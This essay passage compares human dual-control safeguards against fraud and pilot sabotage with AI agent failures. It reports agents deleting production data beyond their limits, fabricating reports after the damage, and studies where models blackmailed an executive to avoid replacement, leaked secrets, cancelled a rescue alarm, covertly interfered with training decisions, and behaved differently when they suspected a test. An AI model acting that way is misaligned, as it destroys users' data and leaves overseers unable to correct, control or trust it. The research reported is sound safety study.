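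Some people in a real workplace would probably refuse any bribe, while others would accept one if it were large enough. The share who would join a fraud is therefore likely to grow with the sum at stake. If 1% would join for a small payment and 5% for a very large one, the chance that both approvers would join rises from one in 10,000 to one in 400 on the payments that matter most.

### Collusion and override in fraud cases

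The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators, surveys examiners every two years about frauds people commit against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. One person acted alone in 51% of the cases, two people took part in 18%, and three or more in 31%. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more.

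The survey covers only detected frauds, and each examiner described only the largest one they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Large frauds may need more people, so the survey could overstate how common collusion is. It could also understate it, if groups are better at hiding what they do. The losses are hard to interpret because more partners may make a larger fraud possible, but the chance of a larger gain may also attract more partners.

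Dual control can prevent most fraud even when a high share of the remaining cases involve collusion. Suppose a company would suffer 100 lone frauds and 20 collusive ones without the rule, and the rule stops 80 of the lone frauds but none of the collusive ones. Half of the remaining 40 frauds are then collusive, although the rule has prevented two-thirds of the total.

A dishonest insider's partner is often someone other than the approver. Other employees made up 48% of the additional participants, vendors 29% and customers 11%. A vendor can help defeat an honest approver by issuing a real invoice for work that nobody did and confirming it when the approver calls to check. Frauds involving vendors had a median loss of $240,000, compared with $200,000 for those involving other employees.

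The idea that involving more people risks exposure also has some support. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employee tips exposed nearly a quarter of the cases. Some of these employees may have turned down an invitation to join the fraud, but many probably just noticed something odd.

A senior manager can often get a second signature without an accomplice by telling a subordinate that a payment is urgent and confidential. The subordinate approves it out of trust or fear. Auditors call this management override, meaning that managers use their authority to get around a control. In the survey, examiners named the override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases and a lack of controls in 33%. The 19% includes overrides by ordinary staff, and the share was about the same at every rank.

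Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000 and lasted 23 months, while those by ordinary employees had a median loss of $50,000 and lasted eight months. Part of the gap is because executives control more money, but they also have more power over the people who are supposed to check them. A reviewer can refuse more easily when their pay and promotion don't depend on the person asking for approval.

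### Germanwings flight 9525

Airliners carry two pilots so that each can catch the other's mistakes and either can land the aircraft if the other falls ill. On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf at 38,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit. Within half a minute, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. According to the French investigators' final report, BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), he had waited until he was alone and then kept the cockpit door locked. He did not respond to air traffic controllers, the door buzzer or violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes after the descent began, killing all 150 people on board.

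The two-pilot arrangement left one pilot alone whenever the other stepped out of the cockpit, which mattered little if a pilot fell ill but a great deal if a pilot intended to crash. If one pilot leaves for five minutes of a two-hour flight and the other falls ill at a random moment during the flight, the chance that it happens in those five minutes is about 4%, whereas a pilot who intends to crash can wait until the other leaves.

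The locked cockpit door made matters worse because it kept the captain out. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to keep attackers out. BEA also describes a case in which the dangerous pilot was outside the cockpit. A captain who was behaving erratically had left the cockpit and tried to get back in with his access code. The first officer stayed at the controls, asked passengers to restrain the captain and landed safely in Texas.

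A second pilot in the cockpit cannot always stop the first from crashing the plane. On a Japan Airlines flight in 1982, the captain pushed the control column forward with both hands while the co-pilot tried to pull it back, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 24 people. On a Royal Air Maroc flight in 1994, the co-pilot could not counter the captain's deliberate dive, which killed 44.

Either officer in a Minuteman crew can keep the crew from launching by not turning a key. In an aircraft, one pilot can start a dive alone, and the other has to notice and fight for the controls. Requiring two pilots to agree on every movement would be hard, because an aircraft needs constant control and a delay can be fatal. A bank, by contrast, can hold a payment until the second person agrees.

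### The two-person cockpit recommendation

Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or find an equivalent way to reduce the risk. When one pilot left, a flight attendant could step in. The attendant could not fly the aircraft but could open the door. The door buzzer sounded more than six minutes before impact, so opening the door then might have been enough to prevent the crash, provided the co-pilot did not use force to stop the attendant.

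Many pilots opposed the recommendation to have two people in the cockpit. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, complained in *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) that the response to an extremely rare event had not begun with a thorough assessment of threats and risks. EASA's online survey drew 3,784 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots. To give organisations more weight, the agency analysed a smaller group of 268 respondents, according to its *Summary of survey results on "Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation"* (2016). Of these, 165 did not consider the recommendation effective and appropriate, 81 did, and 22 had no opinion.

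Among respondents who saw new risks, security was the most common concern. Bringing an attendant into the cockpit gives one more person access to it and means opening the door more often. Respondents also mentioned distraction and the extra work and stress for cabin crew. Many preferred better medical and psychological checks, new door procedures or a toilet inside the cockpit. These were opinions, not measurements. A task force had considered the security concern in 2015 and noted that airlines in many countries already used the procedure, with no reported incidents.

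The French investigators did not recommend a second person in the cockpit or any change to the doors. They argued that no system could prevent threats from both inside and outside the cockpit, according to Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016). In July 2016, EASA relaxed its recommendation and let each airline decide after assessing the risks. Claros (2016), in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, an article for flight crews, called the new guidance "kind of loose".

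On 18 May 2026, EASA returned to recommending two authorised people in the cockpit at all times (*Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, 2026), though a national authority may accept an alternative that an airline shows to be equally safe. The agency cited experience in the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that had adopted the rule voluntarily. It concluded that the rule's added risks did not outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out.

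The revised rule is now mainly meant to protect against a lone pilot falling ill. The second person operates the door, prevents interference with the controls and raises the alarm in an emergency, but may not sit in a pilot's seat unless qualified. EASA considers both incapacitation and deliberate acts very unlikely, and says that medical certification, psychological support and peer support address the risk at its source. The revised rule may well help against a pilot like the one on flight 9525, but it mostly addresses the same threat that two-pilot cockpits already did.

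### Vetting, rotation, leave, audits and punishment

Organisations also use other controls to make a dishonest pair less likely or to stop one sooner, and each control rests on an assumption about people. Vetting depends on a person's past revealing what they will do later. In ACFE's survey, employers had run background checks on 64% of the perpetrators before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying. Vetting may still help, because applicants it kept out could not appear in the survey as perpetrators. But many people have no record when they start, and 21% of the perpetrators had worked for their employer for more than ten years.

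Vetting also depends on people reporting what they know. Two weeks before the Germanwings crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis in the co-pilot and recommended hospital treatment. Neither he nor any of his doctors told the aviation authorities. The airline did not know either, so it had no reason to stop him from flying.

Job rotation moves employees between posts, and compulsory leave makes them stay away while someone else does their work. Both depend on the fraud needing regular attention and the replacement being honest. A clerk who steals one customer's payment and covers the gap with the next customer's money has to keep doing so, and a replacement who doesn't know about the scheme will soon receive a complaint. Leave is much less useful against a single large theft completed in an afternoon.

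Rotating reviewers also makes collusion harder to sustain. Partners in a fraud cannot go to court if one of them breaks the bargain, so they depend on trust, which takes time to build. An employer who keeps changing the reviewer forces the maker to find a new partner and risk exposure each time. However, new reviewers know less about the work and may miss more accidental errors.

To catch an insider, a surprise audit needs evidence that the insider has left and will not have time to remove, and nobody on the audit team can warn the insider. If employees think ahead, the possibility of an audit can deter them even on days when no auditor comes. In the bribery example above, that possibility raises the checker's expected cost of silence.

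Organisations with these controls lost less. In the survey, the median loss was $74,000 with surprise audits and $149,000 without them. For job rotation or compulsory leave, the figures were $65,000 and $128,000. But the median loss was also $100,000 with a code of conduct and $200,000 without one, and a written code is unlikely to halve losses by itself. Well-run organisations probably have more of all these controls and also catch fraud sooner for other reasons.

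As deterrents, dismissal and prosecution rely on people weighing the consequences, having something to lose and thinking they might be caught. Employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators in the survey. They referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, down from 69% in the 2008 edition, and 72% of the referrals led to a conviction. These figures imply that roughly 39% of cases ended in a conviction, although investigators had already solved every case in the survey. Of the perpetrators who were owners or executives, 12% received no internal punishment, compared with 2% of managers and ordinary employees.

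The threat of prison could hardly deter the Germanwings co-pilot, who deliberately crashed the aircraft with himself on board. BEA concluded that fear of losing his right to fly may have contributed to his failure to report his illness. If so, a rule meant to keep unfit pilots out of the cockpit gave him a reason to hide his illness.

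## AI agent failures that look like accidents

In the best-known AI agent failures, an agent destroyed valuable data while doing an ordinary job. No outsider had hijacked the agent, and no one has identified a purpose the damage served. These cases look more like Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders than like a clerk's theft. But an agent's error is honest only if the agent was trying to do what the user asked, which includes staying within the limits the user set.

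### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote the code. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. During the freeze, the agent deleted a live company database, as Nolan reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (2025).

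Lemkin had told the agent to change no code without his permission. According to SFist (2025), its instructions also said to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". These instructions described a maker-checker arrangement, with the agent as maker and Lemkin as checker. But the software evidently did not block changes until Lemkin approved them, so the agent controlled whether he ever saw a proposed change.

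When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent admitted it and wrote that it had "panicked" and ignored his instructions. It had also made up reports and user data, and it told him recovery was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that reverses database changes.

Lemkin took the false statements for a cover-up, but language models also produce fluent falsehoods when they lack the facts, and this one may have had no information about the rollback feature. The agent's claim that it "panicked" also calls for caution, because a model that has to explain its own behaviour will generate a plausible explanation, which may have little to do with the actual cause. The agent's admission therefore can't show whether it lost track of the freeze, as a forgetful employee might, or went ahead in spite of it.

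### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes an incident there in April 2026. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of its system used for testing. The agent ran into a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token from a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses and did not know that it also permitted deletions.

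The maker of PocketOS says an AI agent deleted the company's production database. Railway, its cloud host, kept the backups in the same volume as the live database, so one command removed both in nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to pick up cars from firms that had no record of them. The newest backup still available was three months old, although The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company eventually got its data back.

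Railway's system ran the command without requiring anyone to confirm it, and the guardrails that Cursor advertised did not stop it. The agent had a written rule against destructive commands that the user had not explicitly requested. But the rule, as the agent later quoted it, mentioned only commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code. A sensible employee would see that erasing a storage volume is worse than any of those commands, as the agent itself acknowledged afterwards.

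In that explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that Crane had never asked it to delete anything. The Verge advises some scepticism about details the agent supplied, but at least the last one does not depend on the agent's account of its motives.

The agent made two separate mistakes. Its false belief about the volume was an ordinary misunderstanding, much like the Citibank staff's belief about Flexcube. Its second mistake was deciding to delete a volume at all, which exceeded its job whether or not its guess was right. If the guess had been right, the agent would have erased some test data and perhaps fixed the login problem, and Crane might never have noticed. Incident reports therefore probably miss most cases of this kind, because nothing valuable is lost.

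### Deletions by GPT-5.6 and Claude

In July 2026, several users of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading coding model, lost files they had never asked it to touch. Matt Shumer, the head of an AI start-up, lost almost everything on his Mac. According to the Chinese news report *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026), the model told him that it had caused serious data loss and had stopped the process, but that many files were already gone. Another user, Bruno Lemos, had asked for a small set of test data. The model supplied it and ran some tests, then started a clean-up he had not requested and deleted his live database. He had made a backup by hand an hour earlier.

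OpenAI traced a handful of file deletions to one fault, The Decoder reports. The users had turned on "Full Access Mode", which lets the model act without asking first, and were running it without a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. The model tried to change $HOME, the setting that tells programs where a user's personal folder is, to point to a temporary folder. It then accidentally deleted the personal folder. OpenAI called this "an honest mistake", which fits because the model was trying to work in a temporary folder.

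A deletion in September 2026 is an even clearer case of honest error. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), a user told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to modify only a test copy of a project, but it deleted about 48,000 of the real files in 103 seconds. The agent mistook where the copy ended because of a Windows junction, a folder that points to another folder. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how the agent then reported the damage and apologised.

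Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI recorded an incident inside the company in which a user told the model to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in a data centre), numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find them, so it picked numbers 5, 6 and 7 instead, shut down the programs running on them and removed their working files. It stopped when the user objected, and admitted that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. According to OpenAI, the model reads instructions too loosely and assumes that it may do whatever nobody has clearly forbidden. The *GPT-5.6 system card*, the safety report published with the model, found that it went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

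A second approver would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. An approver who compared 5, 6 and 7 with 1, 2 and 3 would have refused, and so would one who saw a deletion during a code freeze. The $HOME and junction faults would have been much harder to spot, because the commands would have seemed to affect only temporary or test files. The innocent mistakes might have got past an approver more easily than the others.

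### Overreach

These incidents include three kinds of failure. In a misunderstanding, such as the one over the Windows junction, the agent acts on a false belief. In a fabrication, such as the user data Replit's agent made up, it states something it has no basis for. In overreach, to finish its task, the agent breaks a limit it was given.

One way to tell a misunderstanding from overreach is to ask whether one more true fact would have prevented the harm. Claude Code would presumably have left the real files alone if it had been told where the junction led. GPT-5.6 already had the relevant information, which was that it had not found machines 1, 2 and 3. The PocketOS agent would probably have spared the volume if it had been told that it held live data, but it might still have deleted another volume that nobody had asked it to delete.

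Overreach doesn't fit the category of honest error well, because the agent pursues its task but disregards the limits it was given. It doesn't fit fraud well either, since the agent gains nothing and often reports what it did. The nearest human counterpart is Bell and Swain's power-plant worker, who takes a shortcut but intends to serve the plant's interests. An operator has less reason to assume such loyalty in an agent whose training may have rewarded finishing tasks more than respecting limits. If training did that, overreach is a mild form of misalignment.

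*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when they meet harmless obstacles, such as a missing file or a web page that no longer exists. Of 2,000 runs with simulated obstacles, 65% included at least one unsafe act of medium or high severity, and in half of those the agent did not tell the user. When GPT-5 could not find a local file, for example, it went through files outside its task in 53 of 72 runs. Some agents also got around access restrictions. Giving the models more time to think did not help.

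In one trial run, an agent that could not find a text file on a researcher's website read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One of these contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for help with a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account, and the incident eventually reached university administrators and campus security.

Jha and colleagues created the obstacles on purpose, gave several of the agents full access to the computer, and had a language model classify the results, so their figure of 65% is not a rate for everyday use. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 trials on harmless requests that an agent could complete without exceeding its authority. When the user asked for a quick tidy-up of a folder containing two junk files and an old-looking file with the only copy of some passwords, three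 of the four agents deleted the passwords.

In a set of paired trials, Claude Code never overreached when the request stated what the user had authorised. When Qu and colleagues removed that passage and left the rest of the request unchanged, it overreached in 17.1% of trials. The rate also varied with the software around the model. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of trials, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three agents that ask less. Lemkin's experience suggests that a stated limit can still fail, but leaving the limits to the agent's judgement is riskier.

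### The "Hot Mess" study

Most of the damage in these incidents looks haphazard. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether that is typical, and whether it will remain so as models improve. They ran the same model on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into a consistent part and an inconsistent part. Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The two add up to the total:

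Error = bias² + variance

Suppose a company repeatedly runs an agent on the same $1,000 bill. The error is the average squared difference between the amount the agent pays and $1,000. The last column gives error-incoherence, Hägele and colleagues' term for the share of the error that comes from variance.

| Payments in repeated runs | Average payment | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
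|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $1,100 | $1,100 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Half $900, half $1,100 | $1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Half $1,000, half $1,200 | $1,100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.5 |

The agent in the first row behaves as if it had the wrong goal. The agent in the second row pays the right amount on average, but its individual payments keep missing that amount. A checker who sees only a single payment of $1,100 can't tell which kind of agent made it.

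The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed faults in real software, and answered questions meant to reveal dangerous attitudes. For multiple choice, the researchers used a version of the formula suited to probabilities. For the software repairs, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed and measured how far it fell short of passing them all.

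Variance accounted for a larger share of error when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with above-median reasoning had less consistent errors than those below the median, although both groups were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were just as inconsistent or slightly more so.

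Hägele and colleagues expect failures on long tasks to resemble industrial accidents. In their summary of the paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They suggest, but did not test, that small random deviations add up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. When they averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because an action such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged. They also argue that it takes a great deal of training to make a model pursue any goal steadily, including a wrong one.

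This would be fairly good news for dual control, because a second run might well avoid an inconsistent failure but would repeat a consistent one. However, inconsistent failures would cluster on the hardest tasks, as the clerks' misreadings clustered on blurred invoices, so the multiplication rule would still overstate the protection a second run gives.

### Objections to the accident forecast

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic writing as RobertM objected that error-incoherence measures the mix of random and systematic errors a model makes, not how large or dangerous they are. A very capable model could make few errors, nearly all of them random, and still do its worst damage through the rare systematic ones. RobertM also argued that the "Hot Mess" paper overemphasized the cases in which larger models were less consistent, when most of its experiments showed no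 change or greater consistency.

One of the researchers replied in the comments that the mostly random model would still be safer, because a wrong goal would be less likely to persist across instances or over time. The team conceded that "incoherence" was a confusing term and that some of its writing had overstated the implications. It revised the paper and the summary but stood by the finding on task length, which the researcher called "extremely robust".

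*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges that finding, suggesting that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one. The link between length and scatter might then come from the questions and tell us little about the models. This objection seems strongest for multiple choice, where the alternatives are fixed in advance, and weaker for software repair.

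A larger problem is that bias is defined only relative to a known right answer. The method can't easily measure open-ended goals, and a model with a hidden aim might answer every test question correctly, leaving no error to divide into bias and variance. Other experiments have produced what looks like deliberate misconduct. Hägele and colleagues themselves warn that bias could become the main source of error if developers train a model towards the wrong objective.

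Overreach may be systematic rather than random. Three of four agents deleted the same password file, and GPT-5 searched beyond its task in most runs where a file was missing. Neither study split its errors into bias and variance, but errors that recur this often seem unlikely to be random. Whether overreach counts as bias or variance also depends on what one scores. If an agent deletes a different wrong folder on every run, it has high variance when the score is which folder it deletes, and high bias when the score is whether it stays within its limits. The "Hot Mess" results therefore support the forecast of accidents for slips and confusion on long tasks, but give much less reason to expect overreach to be random.

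### How agent error differs from human error

Even an innocent agent makes mistakes in ways that two-person rules did not previously have to handle. Speed is the most obvious difference. Claude Code deleted its 48,000 files at about 466 per second, so a person watching could have saved only a fraction of them. Recovery then depends on copies that the agent can't reach. William Baude, a law professor, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross reports that he got them back because Dropbox had kept earlier versions. PocketOS's backups, by contrast, were in the volume that the agent erased.

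Agents also do far more work than a clerk, so their work is harder to check. If a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day and each takes a minute to review, it needs about 21 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. If only one action in a thousand is wrong, those reviewers have to find ten bad ones among the 10,000 every day.

Instances of one model share the same faults, whereas clerks differ in their habits and weaknesses. The $HOME fault affected unrelated users who had done nothing in common except run the same model with full access. If a fault causes a disaster in one job out of 100,000, a model that does a million jobs a day will cause ten disasters a day on average, and each affected customer may think theirs was a freak event. Similar faults can also appear in different companies' models, whose errors overlap to some degree. In August 2026, Claude wiped a developer's home directory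 after a mix-up over a variable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Shared faults are easier to correct than those of a bank's clerks, because a developer who finds one can fix it in every instance with a single update.

Finally, an agent can confidently report something false without intending to deceive. Jha and colleagues tested GPT-5 on tasks where the web page it needed was missing. When it worked through OpenAI's Codex software, it made false or unsupported claims in 80 of 120 runs. Through each of three other agent systems, it did so in at most two of 120. The model was the same, so the surrounding software must have caused much of the difference.

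A fabricated report can be as effective as a forged invoice at hiding the contradictions that usually expose an honest error. It can also make the harm worse, because a user who believes a deleted database can't be recovered has no reason to try a rollback.

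## AI agent failures that look like insider misconduct

In some experiments, AI agents have caused harm in pursuit of a goal, as dishonest employees usually do. The best known are in *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 Anthropic study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. They put 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers to work in simulated companies, then gave them a reason to act against their employer. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that agentic misalignment is when models "independently choose harmful actions to achieve their goals". Developers have since released newer models, but much of the debate over whether an AI agent can count as an insider still draws on the study.

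### Blackmail, leaks and a cancelled alarm

*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) gives a lawyer's account of the experiments. Each model handled a company's email on its own and usually had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle was about to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs when its replacement would have different goals. Among five leading models from five companies, the lowest rate was 79%.

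A second scenario removed the threat and kept only a conflict of goals. The company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal, and a competitor wrote to ask for confidential plans. The researchers made it clear that the model would not be replaced for refusing and would gain nothing by helping. All 16 models leaked the plans in at least some runs. The rate was 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 6% for GPT-4o, but 99% or 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models.

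In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the alarm that would bring help. On average, the models cancelled it in about 60% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

The researchers also ran the simulations with neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. No model attempted blackmail in these runs, and PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* mentions a single leak, by Llama 4 Maverick. A random malfunction would have turned up in both versions. The models also knew the relevant facts, so their misconduct in the original runs was not a misunderstanding like the one over the Windows junction.

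The failures were also consistent. If blackmail counts as 1 and restraint as 0, a model that blackmails in 96% of runs has a squared bias of about 0.92 and a variance of about 0.04. By the measure in the "Hot Mess" study, only 4% of its error is incoherent.

Salib compares this behaviour with the criminal-law concept of *mens rea*, or a guilty mind. Several models wrote reasoning that weighed the risk of blackmailing someone against the threat of being replaced, and Salib argues that a court would call this intent if a person had written it. Salib acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The comparison with the control runs is better evidence, because it depends only on what the models did.

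### The objection that the scenarios are contrived

Few companies would let an AI agent read evidence of an affair by the executive who is about to replace it. The researchers also removed the harmless options. In some versions, for example, emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Anthropic itself called the server-room scenario "extremely contrived", according to Dataconomy.

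Salib accepts that the figures don't predict how often a working email agent would blackmail its manager, and he thinks many of the models would have tried persuasion first if it had seemed likely to work. But he argues that the experiments show what models do when they run out of acceptable options, and that companies replace old models all the time. Replacement is common, but it rarely happens when a model both knows a damaging secret and has already appealed without success. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a model could act this way, but they are little help in estimating how often it would.

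The models may also have realised that they were in a test. When the researchers asked the models to consider this possibility before acting, they behaved better in the runs where they suspected a test. This suggests that awareness of testing made the results look milder, at least for these models.

A similar incident has occurred outside the laboratory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that contributed code to matplotlib, a software library. When a human maintainer rejected its contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Nobody had planted a secret for the agent to find or closed off its alternatives. One incident can't establish how often this happens, but it makes it harder to dismiss coercion by an agent as something that happens only in simulations.

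### Anthropic's explanation

According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the original blackmail test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the earlier failures, concludes that the main cause was a gap in safety training, rather than accidental rewards for such behaviour or a side effect of training meant to make the model more capable. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to use. When Claude acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned from the internet, including science fiction about AI systems that turn on people.

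Several experiments support this explanation. Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a different name, as though it had partly stepped out of the character it was trained to play. Training one model further on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

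Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI behaved as it did, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked just as well as the best of these examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

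On this explanation, the misconduct looks more like playing a familiar role than acting on a grudge. The blackmail would harm its victim just as much, but the explanation matters for prevention because a developer can change what a model has learned about how AIs behave.

A score of zero on the blackmail test doesn't prove that the underlying problem is gone. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the test, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar ones far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Lynch and colleagues also report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

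### Newer models in 2026

The 2026 study tested newer models in new simulations. In one, an agent at a fictional AI company objected to an experiment because it would stop another model from withdrawing its consent to further training. The project leader overruled the objection. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and recorded whether the agent interfered without permission and whether it told the team.

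| Model | Runs | Hidden interference | Disclosed interference | No unauthorised interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Ten other models | 200 | 0 | 70 | 130 |

Agents interfered in 100 of the 240 runs and told the team in 88 of those. Embezzlers, by contrast, usually have to hide their thefts to continue. Open interference is still a serious failure because the agent overrode someone with the authority to decide, but a supervisor can see it and reverse it.

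These figures do not rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and developed this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Suspecting a test had made the models in 2025 behave better, but it did not clearly do so for Gemini.

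In another simulation, the dishonest insider was human. A start-up founder who was closing his company asked the agent to help hide a $35,000 payment he had made to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In other runs, GPT-5.5 refused to help, or warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. A dishonest clerk who looks for an accomplice risks exposure, and an agent that usually complies would greatly reduce that risk.

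The researchers also tested what agents would do if they believed their employer was publishing a misleading safety result and managers had dismissed their concern. Agents sent confidential information outside the company without permission in nine of 260 runs, involving seven of the 13 models. People would disagree about whether an employee who did this was a whistleblower or a leaker.

### What developers report about their own models

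Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, called the model the company's best-aligned yet, but also said it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model the company had released. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card, explains that both can be true because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. If misbehaviour became five times rarer but each case did ten times as much damage, the expected damage would double.

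In June, Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment and said that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. For its successor, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unauthorised actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. These actions were meant to complete the user's task rather than serve a goal of the model's own, so they look more like overreach than embezzlement. Anthropic found no long-running deception, but it did find that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to state things it knew to be false when an operator instructed it to.

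A rate below 0.01% could still mean up to 100 unauthorised actions per million outputs, and monitoring counts only the actions it detects. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. In August, the company found relevant records that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident from January.

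OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, whether from misuse or misalignment. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company found that the model stayed within its authorised scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor.

OpenAI then decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 29 September 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its own actions honestly (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than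 Predecessor'*, 2026).

Those two weaknesses make each other worse. If a model exceeds its authority in one task per 1,000 and misreports a tenth of those cases, one task in 10,000 involves a hidden violation. Doubling both rates raises that to four in 10,000. Neither weakness shows that GPT-6.1 Astra had a hidden aim, since a model without one would fail the same two tests if it overreached and then fabricated a report.

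### The dispute over calling an agent an insider

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government should treat AI models in sensitive jobs as it treats staff with security clearances. They call the risk from such models "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human personnel. In their view, anything with authorised access whose actions can damage national security counts as an insider. AI models already have this access. The Pentagon runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has had more than 1.3 million users. The harm need not be intentional, because the official US definition covers insiders who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". But many of the rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI.

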